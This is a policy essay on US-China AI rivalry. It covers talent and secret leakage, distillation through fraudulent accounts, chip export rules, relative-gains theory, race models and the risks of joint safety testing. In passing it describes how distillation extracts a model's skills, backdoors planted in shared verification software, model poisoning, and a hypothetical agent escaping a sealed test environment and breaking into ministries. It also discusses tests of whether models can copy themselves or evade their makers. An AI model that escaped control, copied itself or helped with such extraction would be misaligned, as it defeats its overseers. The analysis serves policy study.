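Hiring transfers skill that isn't written down. A Chinese company can hire an engineer away from an American laboratory by offering a better job, and he will bring his judgement with him even if he leaves every file behind. Contracts and trade-secret law forbid him to pass on particular secrets, but he will still remember which experiments failed.

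The clearest evidence is for theft, and it comes from a criminal trial. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying internal files in 2022, according to the US Justice Department. He avoided detection by pasting their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into new documents and uploading those to a private account. While still employed at Google, he worked for one Chinese start-up and founded another. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files dealt mainly with cluster engineering, specifically the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. The case shows that one employee can take thousands of pages undetected for months, but not that China's best models benefited from them. Because Google designs its own chips, a company without those chips could apply only part of what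 he took.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is the channel that American companies complain about most. The copying company opens many accounts with the American developer, sends a very large number of questions chosen to draw out the skill it wants, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy picks up some of the original's abilities, although its makers never see the weights or the training method. They gain most if the original shows its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

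In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek the same month, and the White House also accused Chinese companies of distillation that year. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. The accusation and the denial only partly conflict, because Anthropic's count of accounts, if correct, shows that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but not how much this improved the Chinese models. ChinaTalk warns that people use "distillation" loosely for very different practices, and that it is only one of the ways China follows the United States.

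Developers are now trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and several companies hide their models' chain of thought, which has reportedly become a problem for DeepSeek. A blunter method is to restrict access by nationality, as in June 2026, when a suspension cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic models. Such a restriction is poorly targeted against distillation because it shuts out a Canadian doctor but not someone in Shanghai who rents an American's account.

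### Whether anything is left to protect

An opponent of Trump's argument can say that refusing to cooperate protects very little, because there are so many leaks that China would soon learn anything it might learn from talks anyway.

Secrecy in AI buys only time, as the objection says, but more leaks could still do harm. What China picks up now is late and incomplete. Someone who distils a model gets its answers but not how it was trained, and someone who reads a blog post learns that a method works but not the settings that made it work. A partner in a joint project would learn both the training process and the settings. Because the lead is short, each month is a large share of it. A transfer worth two months would take away a third of a six-month lead, though it would hardly matter if the lead were ten years.

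A transfer therefore shortens the American lead by the time it saves China. That is a few weeks for a method that Chinese engineers are about to find in a published paper, but it could be the whole lead for the weights of an unreleased model.

How much the United States would lose by sharing its secrets also changes over time. The objection was stronger in July, when Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up, than in late November. As American companies get better at stopping distillation and theft, their secrets become more valuable, and the country would lose more by giving them away in an agreement. Good security would therefore strengthen Trump's argument. While security is poor, locking down the laboratories would protect the lead better than staying away from talks.

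### The part of the lead that talks do not transfer

Part of the lead is in chips rather than knowledge. While Xi was in Washington in September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called advanced American chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they had not been part of the negotiations, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

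A secret spreads by copying, so its original owner still has it afterwards, whereas a chip is a physical object that has to be manufactured and shipped and can be in only one place at a time. Even if China knew exactly how a chip works, it could not produce it soon, because it would still lack the factories. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, The Straits Times reports. He has an interest in saying so, but "many years" is far longer than any estimate of China's lag in models.

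The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Under the formula for the value of a secret, each doubling of computing power is worth 4.6 to 7.6 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so China would be about 18 to 30 months behind if methods were equal and every chip counted. The real lag is around six and a half months. The comparison is crude, since many chips serve customers instead of training new models, and a country's total is spread over many companies. But it suggests that chips are a large part of the American advantage, and that China makes up for much of its shortage with clever methods and by following closely.

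The United States has loosened its chip controls as well as tightened them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it easier to sell certain chips to China. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, had presumed it would refuse such sales, but now decides case by case. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. Bessent said in November that the H200, which he described as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy, and that few orders had come in because the Chinese were trying to develop their own.

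The bureau then tightened the controls on Chinese companies abroad. On 31 May it issued guidance that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent time on American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without buying them.

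The rule of 16 November deals with renting, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes its two main parts. First, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days after the rule starts to get a licence. Second, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the government sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they file monthly reports, and so are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

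Twelve million units equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips at full power, and the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough to run a model for many customers but not to train a leading one quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train. At 40 percent of their top speed, a realistic figure for training, 750 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 calculations a second and need more than seven months to do the same. That delay would roughly double the finished model's lag.

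The rule may already be having effects. Tom's Hardware collects reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it can get fewer advanced chips, and that data centres in the region have computing power nobody is renting. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the rule. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reports that four days before it came out, he and two other chairmen had called for adding four more bills on chips and remote access to the annual defence law. Meanwhile, DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

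None of these controls depends on whether the two governments talk. Washington can discuss incidents with Beijing and refuse a chip licence on the same day, and it did roughly that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. But customs officers can't stop a method for getting more out of each chip.

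## When a leader loses by sharing

The last two premises of Trump's argument are that China would gain more from an exchange than the United States would, and that the lead is worth more than anything cooperation offers. Both concern what a country should want when it deals with a rival, which political scientists debated long before countries competed over AI. Game theorists have since modeled races for dangerous technologies, including some 2026 models of races between AI companies. Some of their results support Trump's argument and others count against it, and much depends on what winning the race would bring.

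### Minding what the rival gets

Relative gains are what one side gets from an agreement compared with what its rival gets. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used them to explain why states cooperate less than optimists expect. Realists like him hold that countries can never fully trust one another because no authority above them enforces their promises. A partner that gains more from a deal may be stronger in a later dispute, so a state may turn down a deal that would make it richer if its partner would gain more.

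Grieco also put the idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes and criticises. Let A be the state's own gain, B its partner's gain and k its sensitivity to the gap between them. The state values the deal at

A − k(B − A)

Suppose an exchange of AI methods would be worth 5 to the United States and 8 to China. Washington would value the deal at its own 5 minus k times the gap of 3. That comes to 5 if k is zero, 3.5 if k is 0.5, and 2.6 if k is 0.8. Washington would accept in all three cases and refuse only if k rose above about 1.67.

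A more jealous government might subtract k times China's entire gain, not just k times the gap. It would then accept the same deal at k = 0.5, valuing it at +1, but refuse it at k = 0.8, valuing it at −1.4. Under Grieco's milder formula, a state has no reason to refuse a profitable deal if it gains at least as much as its partner, however large k is. Trump can therefore use this theory to justify refusing a profitable deal only if China would gain more than the United States.

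Lieshout pointed out that the formula is also milder than Grieco's prose. If a state expects 25 and its partner 60, then at k = 0.7 the state still values the deal at 0.5 and accepts, although Grieco had written that states shun such bargains. Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, was that a state should compare a deal with what will happen without one. A country that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more. Similarly, Washington might resent China getting more out of an incident channel, but that would matter little if the alternative were a war over a misunderstood cyberattack.

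How large k should be depends on the circumstances, and Grieco named five that raise it. Tucker (1991), in *Partners and rivals*, lists them in a note. Sensitivity is higher if:

- the partner is a long-term adversary and not an ally;
- the subject is security and not economics;
- the state's relative power has been declining;
- gains in the field readily turn into new capabilities in the same field;
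- those capabilities carry over easily to other fields.

Frontier AI meets almost all of these conditions. An American training method would help China improve its next model, and a better model would help with weapons and hacking as well as with industry. Only the decline in American power is doubtful, since Chinese models were catching up until the summer of 2026 but may have fallen further behind since. Grieco's theory would therefore predict a high k in Washington under almost any president.

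### When an advantage matters

The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. If two of ten equal countries make a deal worth 5 to one and 8 to the other, the country that gains 5 falls 3 behind its partner but moves 5 ahead of each of the other eight, so it has good reason to sign. If the two partners are the only countries that matter, the deal just leaves it 3 behind its partner.

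When Trump says there is nobody in third place, he is describing the situation in which relative gains count most. His case would be weaker if a third country could match American and Chinese models, because the United States might then fall behind that country by refusing deals that the other country accepted. Grieco did not accept Snidal's result. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that did not need those assumptions. Their dispute is about what happens when there are many countries, so it hardly affects AI as long as only two are at the frontier.

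Robert Powell asked why a state should mind its rival's gain. In his model (*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, 1991), states care only about their own welfare, but the constraints on them vary. Each state has good reason to fear the other's gains if the side that pulls ahead can profitably turn its advantage against the other, for instance because it would lose little by fighting. Otherwise, each can ignore them. On this view, k measures how dangerous the surroundings are, and it can change from one subject to the next. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, concludes that both schools have confused cause and effect. Anyone who explains a refusal by a state's concern for relative gains still has to explain why the state has that concern.

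Powell's answer lets us sort knowledge by whether China could use it against the United States. A better method for reading X-rays would hardly help China do that, but a better method for finding weaknesses in computer networks could. However, one frontier model may do both jobs, so the same training method improves both. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states are sensitive to a partner's gains.

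Even strong concern about relative gains may only delay agreement. Ebina (2022) modelled governments that choose negotiators and can resume talks repeatedly. However much the governments cared about relative gains, they could eventually reach a result that neither could improve for itself without harming the other. But strong concern slowed progress and reduced their incentive to resume talks.

### Whether the first to arrive wins for good

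The usual case for cooperation between rivals depends on their meeting again. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives an example in which two players each lose 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both refuse. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always refuse, and a player who might cheat has to consider the rounds that remain. But the essay notes that the game changes completely if one side can eliminate the other, because then there may be no next round.

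If Trump is right that the AI race will have a single winner, it is a game of that kind, and the fifth premise is almost certainly true. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, makes a similar assumption, that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, treats domination by the winner as a real possibility. It contrasts AI with nuclear arsenals. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from being able to do it twice, so a nuclear race can stop, whereas better AI keeps bringing new abilities.

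A lead of some months can become permanent only if, among other things, it turns into a large lead in ability. If the ability of the best models doubled every year, a country six months ahead would have models about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If it doubled every month, they would be 64 times as good. Those who expect a decisive win therefore usually expect progress to accelerate sharply. Stafford and Trager cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself might soon reach abilities that people could hardly comprehend. They add that this is not guaranteed, because each improvement may be much harder than the last.

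The leader must also keep the rival from catching up. Chinese companies are now about six months behind, and even if a country's models were 64 times as good, its rival would match them six months later unless the country used that time to prevent it. It would have to turn software into factories, weapons or control of networks faster than the rival could respond. It would also have to keep control of its own model, since neither country would win if the model escaped its makers.

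Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, dispute that the rival would wait. They argue that if one state bid aggressively for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

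*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement as a possible default. States might escalate from hacking and secretly corrupting ("poisoning") models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. They might do so because they fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage or build an AI it cannot control.

How far this weakens Trump's case depends on whether the threat is believable. An attack on American data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, and a Chinese leader might prefer to come second. He would also have to know that a decisive project existed and where it was. A government that feared sabotage might even become more secretive. Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend sharing either. They want states to strengthen their own economies and armed forces and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

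Still, the argument exposes a problem with believing that the winner takes everything. If Beijing shares that belief, China has more reason to attack as the United States gets closer to winning, which makes the lead more dangerous to hold.

### The price of sharing a safety method

Arithmetic shows when a leader who fears both catastrophe and defeat should give a safety method away. Let r be the chance that the rival gets first to some very powerful AI, and q the chance that the rival's AI then causes a catastrophe. C is what the catastrophe would cost the leader, and V is what the leader would lose if the rival won safely. If the leader's own AI carries no risk of accident, its expected loss is

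r[qC + (1 − q)V]

Suppose the United States gives China a method that makes a catastrophe less likely but also helps China improve its models. The chance that China arrives first, r, rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and the chance that its AI then goes wrong, q, falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Let C be 100. These numbers are invented to show how the decision depends on V, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| V, the cost of a safe Chinese victory | Expected loss if the US keeps the method | Expected loss if it shares | Highest r at which sharing does not add to the loss |
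|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 31.4% |
| 40 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 25.2% |
| 60 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 22.5% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 20.0% |

The leader gains by sharing as long as V is below about 41. An American who thinks a safe Chinese victory would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe should therefore share the method, while one who thinks it would be three-fifths as bad should keep it secret, even if the two agree on every technical fact. Someone who considers a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe would see no value in making Chinese AI safer and should reject sharing anything that helps China in the race.

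The other dispute is about how much sharing would change r. If the method gave China no help in the race, r would stay at 0.20 and sharing would reduce the expected loss for every V below 100. Most people who fear Chinese dominance but fear human extinction more would then have reason to share. Whether a given method meets this condition is a technical question.

Sharing could also increase the expected loss if Chinese engineers used the safer method as an excuse to take new risks elsewhere. In that case, q might fall only to 0.2. The expected loss at V = 20 would then rise from 8.8 to 9.0, so even someone with little fear of a Chinese victory would regret the deal.

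The assumption that American AI carries no risk, by contrast, favors not sharing. Suppose an American victory has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At V = 60, the total expected loss without sharing is then 22.4. If the two countries exchange safety methods and the American risk falls to 8 percent, the total is 22.0. A small improvement in the leader's own safety can reverse the result because the leader is most likely to arrive first. So it matters a good deal whether China has safety methods that would help the United States.

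### What rivals do when they know more about each other

In the arithmetic, the leader can lower q by handing over a method. In a real race, though, both sides choose how careful to be, and each watches the other. Formal models are attempts to predict those choices.

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models several teams competing to build the first AI, each of which can move faster by neglecting safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks contributes more to success than skill does. To the authors' surprise, information about rivals also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing has to guess how close its rivals are.

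If American and Chinese officials described their tests to each other and revealed how good their models were, each side might find that the other was closer than it had thought and speed up its own work. This is a problem for supporters of cooperation, and it would remain even if neither side stole secrets or learned the other's training methods.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Under a standard formula for contests, a side with a performance of 11 against a rival's 10 might win 52 percent of the time in an indecisive race and 87 percent in a very decisive one. In their model, states choose between safety and performance when building a military technology that could cause a disaster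 for everyone. Once they learn each other's abilities, states that are far apart in ability compete less, while closely matched states cut safety drastically.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is, on balance, safer than private information except in highly decisive races. The older result fits this pattern, because Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the team in front wins outright. If the winner takes everything, Americans who fear a race have a reason to be careful about telling China how capable their models are. If second place is worth having, openness would more often make the race safer.

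Mistaken beliefs can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a country that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and raises the risk. American executives who believed the July reports that Kimi K3 had nearly matched American models might have cut their testing short, and the government testers' less favorable results would have reassured them.

### Whether a rival that falls behind is safer

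Trump wants China to stay behind, and one model gives a safety reason for this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology. But this result does not generally hold for highly hostile rivals, and many people in Washington and Beijing would describe the two countries as highly hostile.

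Experiments with people suggest the opposite. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simplified race between two companies. In each round, a company can develop safely and advance 1 point, or develop unsafely and advance 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. A company that chooses the unsafe option more often runs a greater risk of losing both the prize and all its earnings at the end. A company two points behind an opponent that develops safely needs four unsafe rounds to catch up, so a player who wants the prize is tempted to start developing unsafely at once.

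*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more risks when they were behind, and that their choices also depended on their own and their opponents' earlier moves. Players kept making unsafe choices even when they themselves faced substantial danger. If governments behave like these players, keeping China behind would make its developers less careful, and q would rise as r fell.

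The findings about falling behind came from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns after the data are in, so they need to be repeated. Players who gambled also risked only their own winnings, while an AI catastrophe could hit both countries. And people playing for small sums may not behave as a politburo would. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that a country that is behind will accept staying there.

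### Racing, pausing and paying for restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines Amodei's proposal of that September to "pace the frontier", or slow development so that safety research can catch up. In the paper's game, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their models, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and danger grows as the better model gets further ahead of it. In what the paper calls pacing, the follower always develops at full speed. The leader does so until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then stops until either safety research or the follower catches up.

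An example with invented numbers shows how a leader could lose its lead by stopping for safety. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI development at full speed. If the leader starts level with safety research and races for six months, it will be three months' work ahead of what is safe. If it then stops, safety research will need another six months to catch up, and in that time a follower six months behind will erase the whole lead. An American government with a lead of about that size might well refuse to stop.

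The model assumes that safety research moves at a fixed speed, but joint work might change that speed. If safety research ran at three-quarters of full speed, the leader would be only a month and a half ahead of it after the same six months. The leader could then resume after a two-month pause and keep four months of its lead. Someone who expects a pause to become necessary has a selfish reason to want faster safety research, whoever does it.

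When neither firm in this model is ahead, both pause while they are not too far above the safety line but race once they are further above it, so restraint can fail when the danger is already high. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on a race of the same design, in which the firms can race for ever only when the risk is low. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, which counts in favour of some openness. A company that keeps its best model in house for months gives its rival reason to suspect that its pause is not real.

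*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Trump's argument is about the contest. A company that ignores the harm it does to others has a reason to go too fast even if it does not care who wins, and two governments could address that problem without ending their rivalry. The paper also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. American laboratories race against each other as well as against China, so some of the pressure to race would remain even if China dropped out.

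Trump assumes that a leader who shares gets little in return. Tucker studied the same problem for companies that build advanced technology together. A leader has little to learn from a very weak partner and risks its position with one that is almost its equal, so it does best with a partner in between. In his formula, the ideal partner's ability is ln(b/a) times the leader's, where b is the weight of the benefits and a is the leader's sensitivity to losing its position. This is about 0.69 if b is twice a, and about 0.41 if b is one and a half times a. The more a leader fears being overtaken, the weaker the partner it wants. The deal can happen only if the weaker partner compensates the leader for its loss of position.

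China could offer restraint in return for American discoveries. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one particularly dangerous technology. Paying the laggard money instead would not work. After a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and go on racing. With regular payments, the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has to keep its word. The arrangement can survive even if neither side can observe the other perfectly.

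In Stafford and Trager's model, when being first is worth a great deal, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader far in front has no need to share research in exchange for its rival's restraint. China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing power, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is the right size. Stafford and Trager also leave out investment in safety and assume that both sides know what a unit of research is worth. Neither government listed an exchange of research for restraint among the summit's results.

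Their bargain also answers Trump only if the leader can choose what it shares. American negotiators would have to pick discoveries that China wants but that do not lead to the technology it has promised not to pursue. One training method can improve both a general-purpose model's medical advice and its hacking, so the negotiators would need to know in some detail what China could do with each method.

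## What safety work would reveal

Most joint safety work would pass less American knowledge on to China than a joint training run, but more than a telephone call about an accident, which would pass on none. How much it gives away depends on what the researchers do together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluation, four areas in which countries have begun to cooperate or experts have urged them to. For each area, the paper assesses how far cooperation would expose a country to four risks.

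### How cooperation can backfire

Safety work can also make AI more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Hendrycks and Mazeika, calls this side effect a capability externality. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the model to give answers that this program scores highly. The model learns to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it also learns to follow instructions, which is most of what paying customers want.

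A country in the lead has more to fear from an advance that helps only its rival. Trump meant this kind of loss when he spoke of giving away secrets. Such an advance can happen when American engineers explain a technique that only they know, or when one side lends the other computing power for a safety project.

Cooperation can also expose secrets unrelated to building AI. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's electricity grid, researchers have to know where the grid is weak, and few governments would tell a rival that.

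Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm. Someone who helps write a shared program can leave a backdoor in it, a hidden way in that only they know about.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, add a danger that is not on this list. In "track II" dialogues, unofficial talks where private citizens from two countries discuss issues their governments find difficult, a participant can reveal how good his country's models are without revealing how to build them. If an American mentions that a company has started testing its models for the ability to design a virus, or has suddenly tightened its security, his listeners may conclude that the models are close to having that ability. China would learn no technique from either remark, but it would learn something about the size of the American lead, and that knowledge can make a close race more reckless.

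### Checking claims and writing down procedures

Verification means checking another party's claim about its AI systems or computing power. It differs from testing in what the checker is allowed to find out. A tester might try to discover what data a model was trained on, while a verifier is given a model and a dataset and checks the claim that the model was trained on that dataset. Both sides know the question in advance, so the answer should contain few surprises. Bucknall and colleagues therefore see little danger that verification will help anyone improve their models. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not help anyone train a better model.

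Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, might reveal more than other safety work. While working on a proof, researchers might discover properties of a model that its own developers did not know about. But existing methods do not work on language models, so this risk is remote.

The more immediate danger is that inspectors would learn more than they came to check. If both governments agreed to cap the computing power in any one data centre, a Chinese inspector counting the chips in an American one would also see which chips they were, how the building was guarded and perhaps where its hardware was vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls such accidental disclosure a central impediment to many forms of verification. The disclosure could be damaging, because knowledge about running large clusters stays valuable for years.

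A dishonest partner could also corrupt the check. If Chinese engineers helped write the software that counts chips, they might build in a flaw that made it report 5,000 chips when there were 10,000. China could then break the agreement while appearing to comply, and the Americans would be worse off than with no check, because they would believe the false number.

Shared protocols carry less risk because the participants write down what both sides already know. A protocol might define what counts as an AI incident, or the point at which a model is too dangerous to release. Even a standard for protecting model weights can stay general, just as countries agree on encryption standards and then build their own secure systems. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according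 to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Most rules are public, so such a conversation seems unlikely to help anyone improve a model.

The risks with protocols are mostly political. Governments and companies like to write standards that suit their own products, which could cost an American company money without exposing its secrets. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that Chinese actors pushed through a United Nations agency and then enforced on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

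### Shared tools and tests

Infrastructure here means the software and computing power that safety researchers use. A cluster that two countries build for safety experiments can also train a more dangerous model, and software that speeds up safety research may speed up other research too. A partner who helps build the system could also plant a backdoor in it. But two countries that share a cluster can watch what the other does on it, so misuse would be hard to hide. Some shared software is almost harmless. For example, a government can use Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's general framework for testing models, without revealing anything about its own computers.

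Evaluation is harder to share because good testers have to make models perform well. A criminal who wants a model to help him hack a bank will try many ways of asking, so a tester who asks once and reports a failure has learned very little. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means techniques for getting a model to perform as well as it can. One technique was to add "think step by step" to a question. Models that wrote out their working did much better on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A developer who first heard of the technique at a meeting on safety testing could have used it to improve their own model the same day.

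Suppose an American model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks when simply asked, and 45 once testers give it suitable tools and a better way of planning. If the Americans share the score of 45, the Chinese learn how strong the model is. If they share the tasks, Chinese developers get a target to train towards. If they explain the tools and the planning method, the Chinese may be able to improve their own models by a similar amount. Trump's argument best fits this last disclosure.

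How much a safety test reveals depends as much on its subject as on its technique. To write good questions about making a pathogen, an expert has to know which steps usually defeat a beginner, and the questions may reveal those steps. Tests for false or biased answers don't require such expertise. Tests in many languages even give countries a reason to work together, since each knows its own language and culture best.

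### What the ratings rest on

Bucknall and colleagues rate the four areas as follows.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
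| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols best suit cooperation between rivals, though they do not advise against the other two. The ratings are their own judgement, made without experiments or a numerical definition of "moderate", and they call the table a preliminary assessment. They left the benefits of cooperation for others to study, so a low-risk area might still not be worth cooperating on. Siddiqui and another author work for the Safe AI Forum, which holds talks with Chinese scholars and has an interest in finding such talks safe.

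The table's rows are too broad, since each covers very different activities. A test for biased answers and a test of hacking ability both count as evaluation, but a government could publish the first and would probably classify the second. The rating of "minimal to moderate" for how much evaluation would help a rival is also hard to interpret. By the earlier estimate of what a secret is worth, an elicitation technique that improved a model as much as doubling its training computation would be worth four to eight months. Most techniques will be worth far less, but the same rating could describe either.

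A larger group came to a similar view the following year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May and has more than 100 contributors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. It cites Bucknall and colleagues and calls research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Bucknall and several of his co-authors contributed to it, so it is not independent confirmation of their view. The contributors from rival companies are better evidence, because they know what their employers want to keep secret and still thought there was a good deal to discuss. Their participation does not, however, commit their employers to anything.

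The Singapore document also goes further than the 2025 paper. Its research priorities include harder tests of hacking ability and studies of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. These may well be the most urgent tests, but they would also reveal the most to a rival.

### What the 2026 agreements would give away

The incident channel comes closest to a shared protocol. Officials could agree in advance on a form for warnings, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to answer a question about training methods.

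Even a warning that leaves those methods out would reveal something about what American AI can do. If an American official reports that an agent has broken out of a sealed test environment and entered three Chinese ministries, Beijing learns that an American company has an agent that can do this. The ministries might have worked that out from the attack. A warning sent before any damage was done would be more useful, but it would also tell Beijing more that it did not already know.

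The general dialogue on risks and benefits should reveal even less, provided the officials stick to public information. But what they emphasize can still reveal something. Guest and Williams point out that if a delegation talks mainly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other side may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that models in the delegation's country have become better at them.

Bessent's exchange of testing practices is harder to judge because it could include almost anything from an organisation chart to a working method for hacking. The table applies the two papers' reasoning to what officials might share. The ratings are rough, and neither paper gives them in this form.

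| What the two sides might exchange | What a listener could learn | Risk to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests a model, when, and who can delay its release | How the other side organises its work | Low |
| How to set up a team that tries to make a model misbehave | General methods, many of them public | Low |
| Tests of whether a model can escape human control | Some methods that also help in building agents | Low to moderate |
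| Results for an unreleased model | How far ahead the other side is | Moderate |
| Elicitation techniques | How to get more out of its own models | High for the best techniques |
| Questions and expert knowledge for cyber and biological tests | Knowledge that could help with weapons | High |

Those who favour an exchange disagree about where it should stop. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, wants the two countries to discuss how best to organise "red teams", the groups that deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving so that its makers can fix it. It would not have either side share how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* goes further, arguing that it should be possible to exchange the best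 ways of red-teaming models for biological and chemical weapons risks. That exchange could be limited to how the work is organised, but useful advice on the best methods would soon involve the prompts and the biology.

Guest and Williams would share technical details about tests of whether a model can evade its makers, for instance by copying itself to another computer, but not about tests of whether it can help with an attack. China could use a model that hacks well to attack the United States, but it could hardly use one that ignores Chinese orders. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would include both kinds of test, such as whether a model can discover new pathogens and whether it can escape human control. He admits that testing for an ability can be close to building it, and suggests that the talks move to broader approaches if technical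 exchanges seem too risky.

Guest and Williams's line is the better one for a first exchange, but it has become less clear since they drew it in May 2024. They already warned that work on whether a model can survive and copy itself without help might be useful to anyone who designs AI agents. Companies were only beginning to sell agents then, but agents have since become a main product of the industry, so a good test of how independently a model can act has become more commercially valuable.

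In practice, the first exchange may have to be limited to procedure. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that an American executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. American officials have therefore already decided that some of this work is secret, and they are unlikely to explain it to China. In China, many ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, so an American tester willing to share a method might not know whom to share it with.

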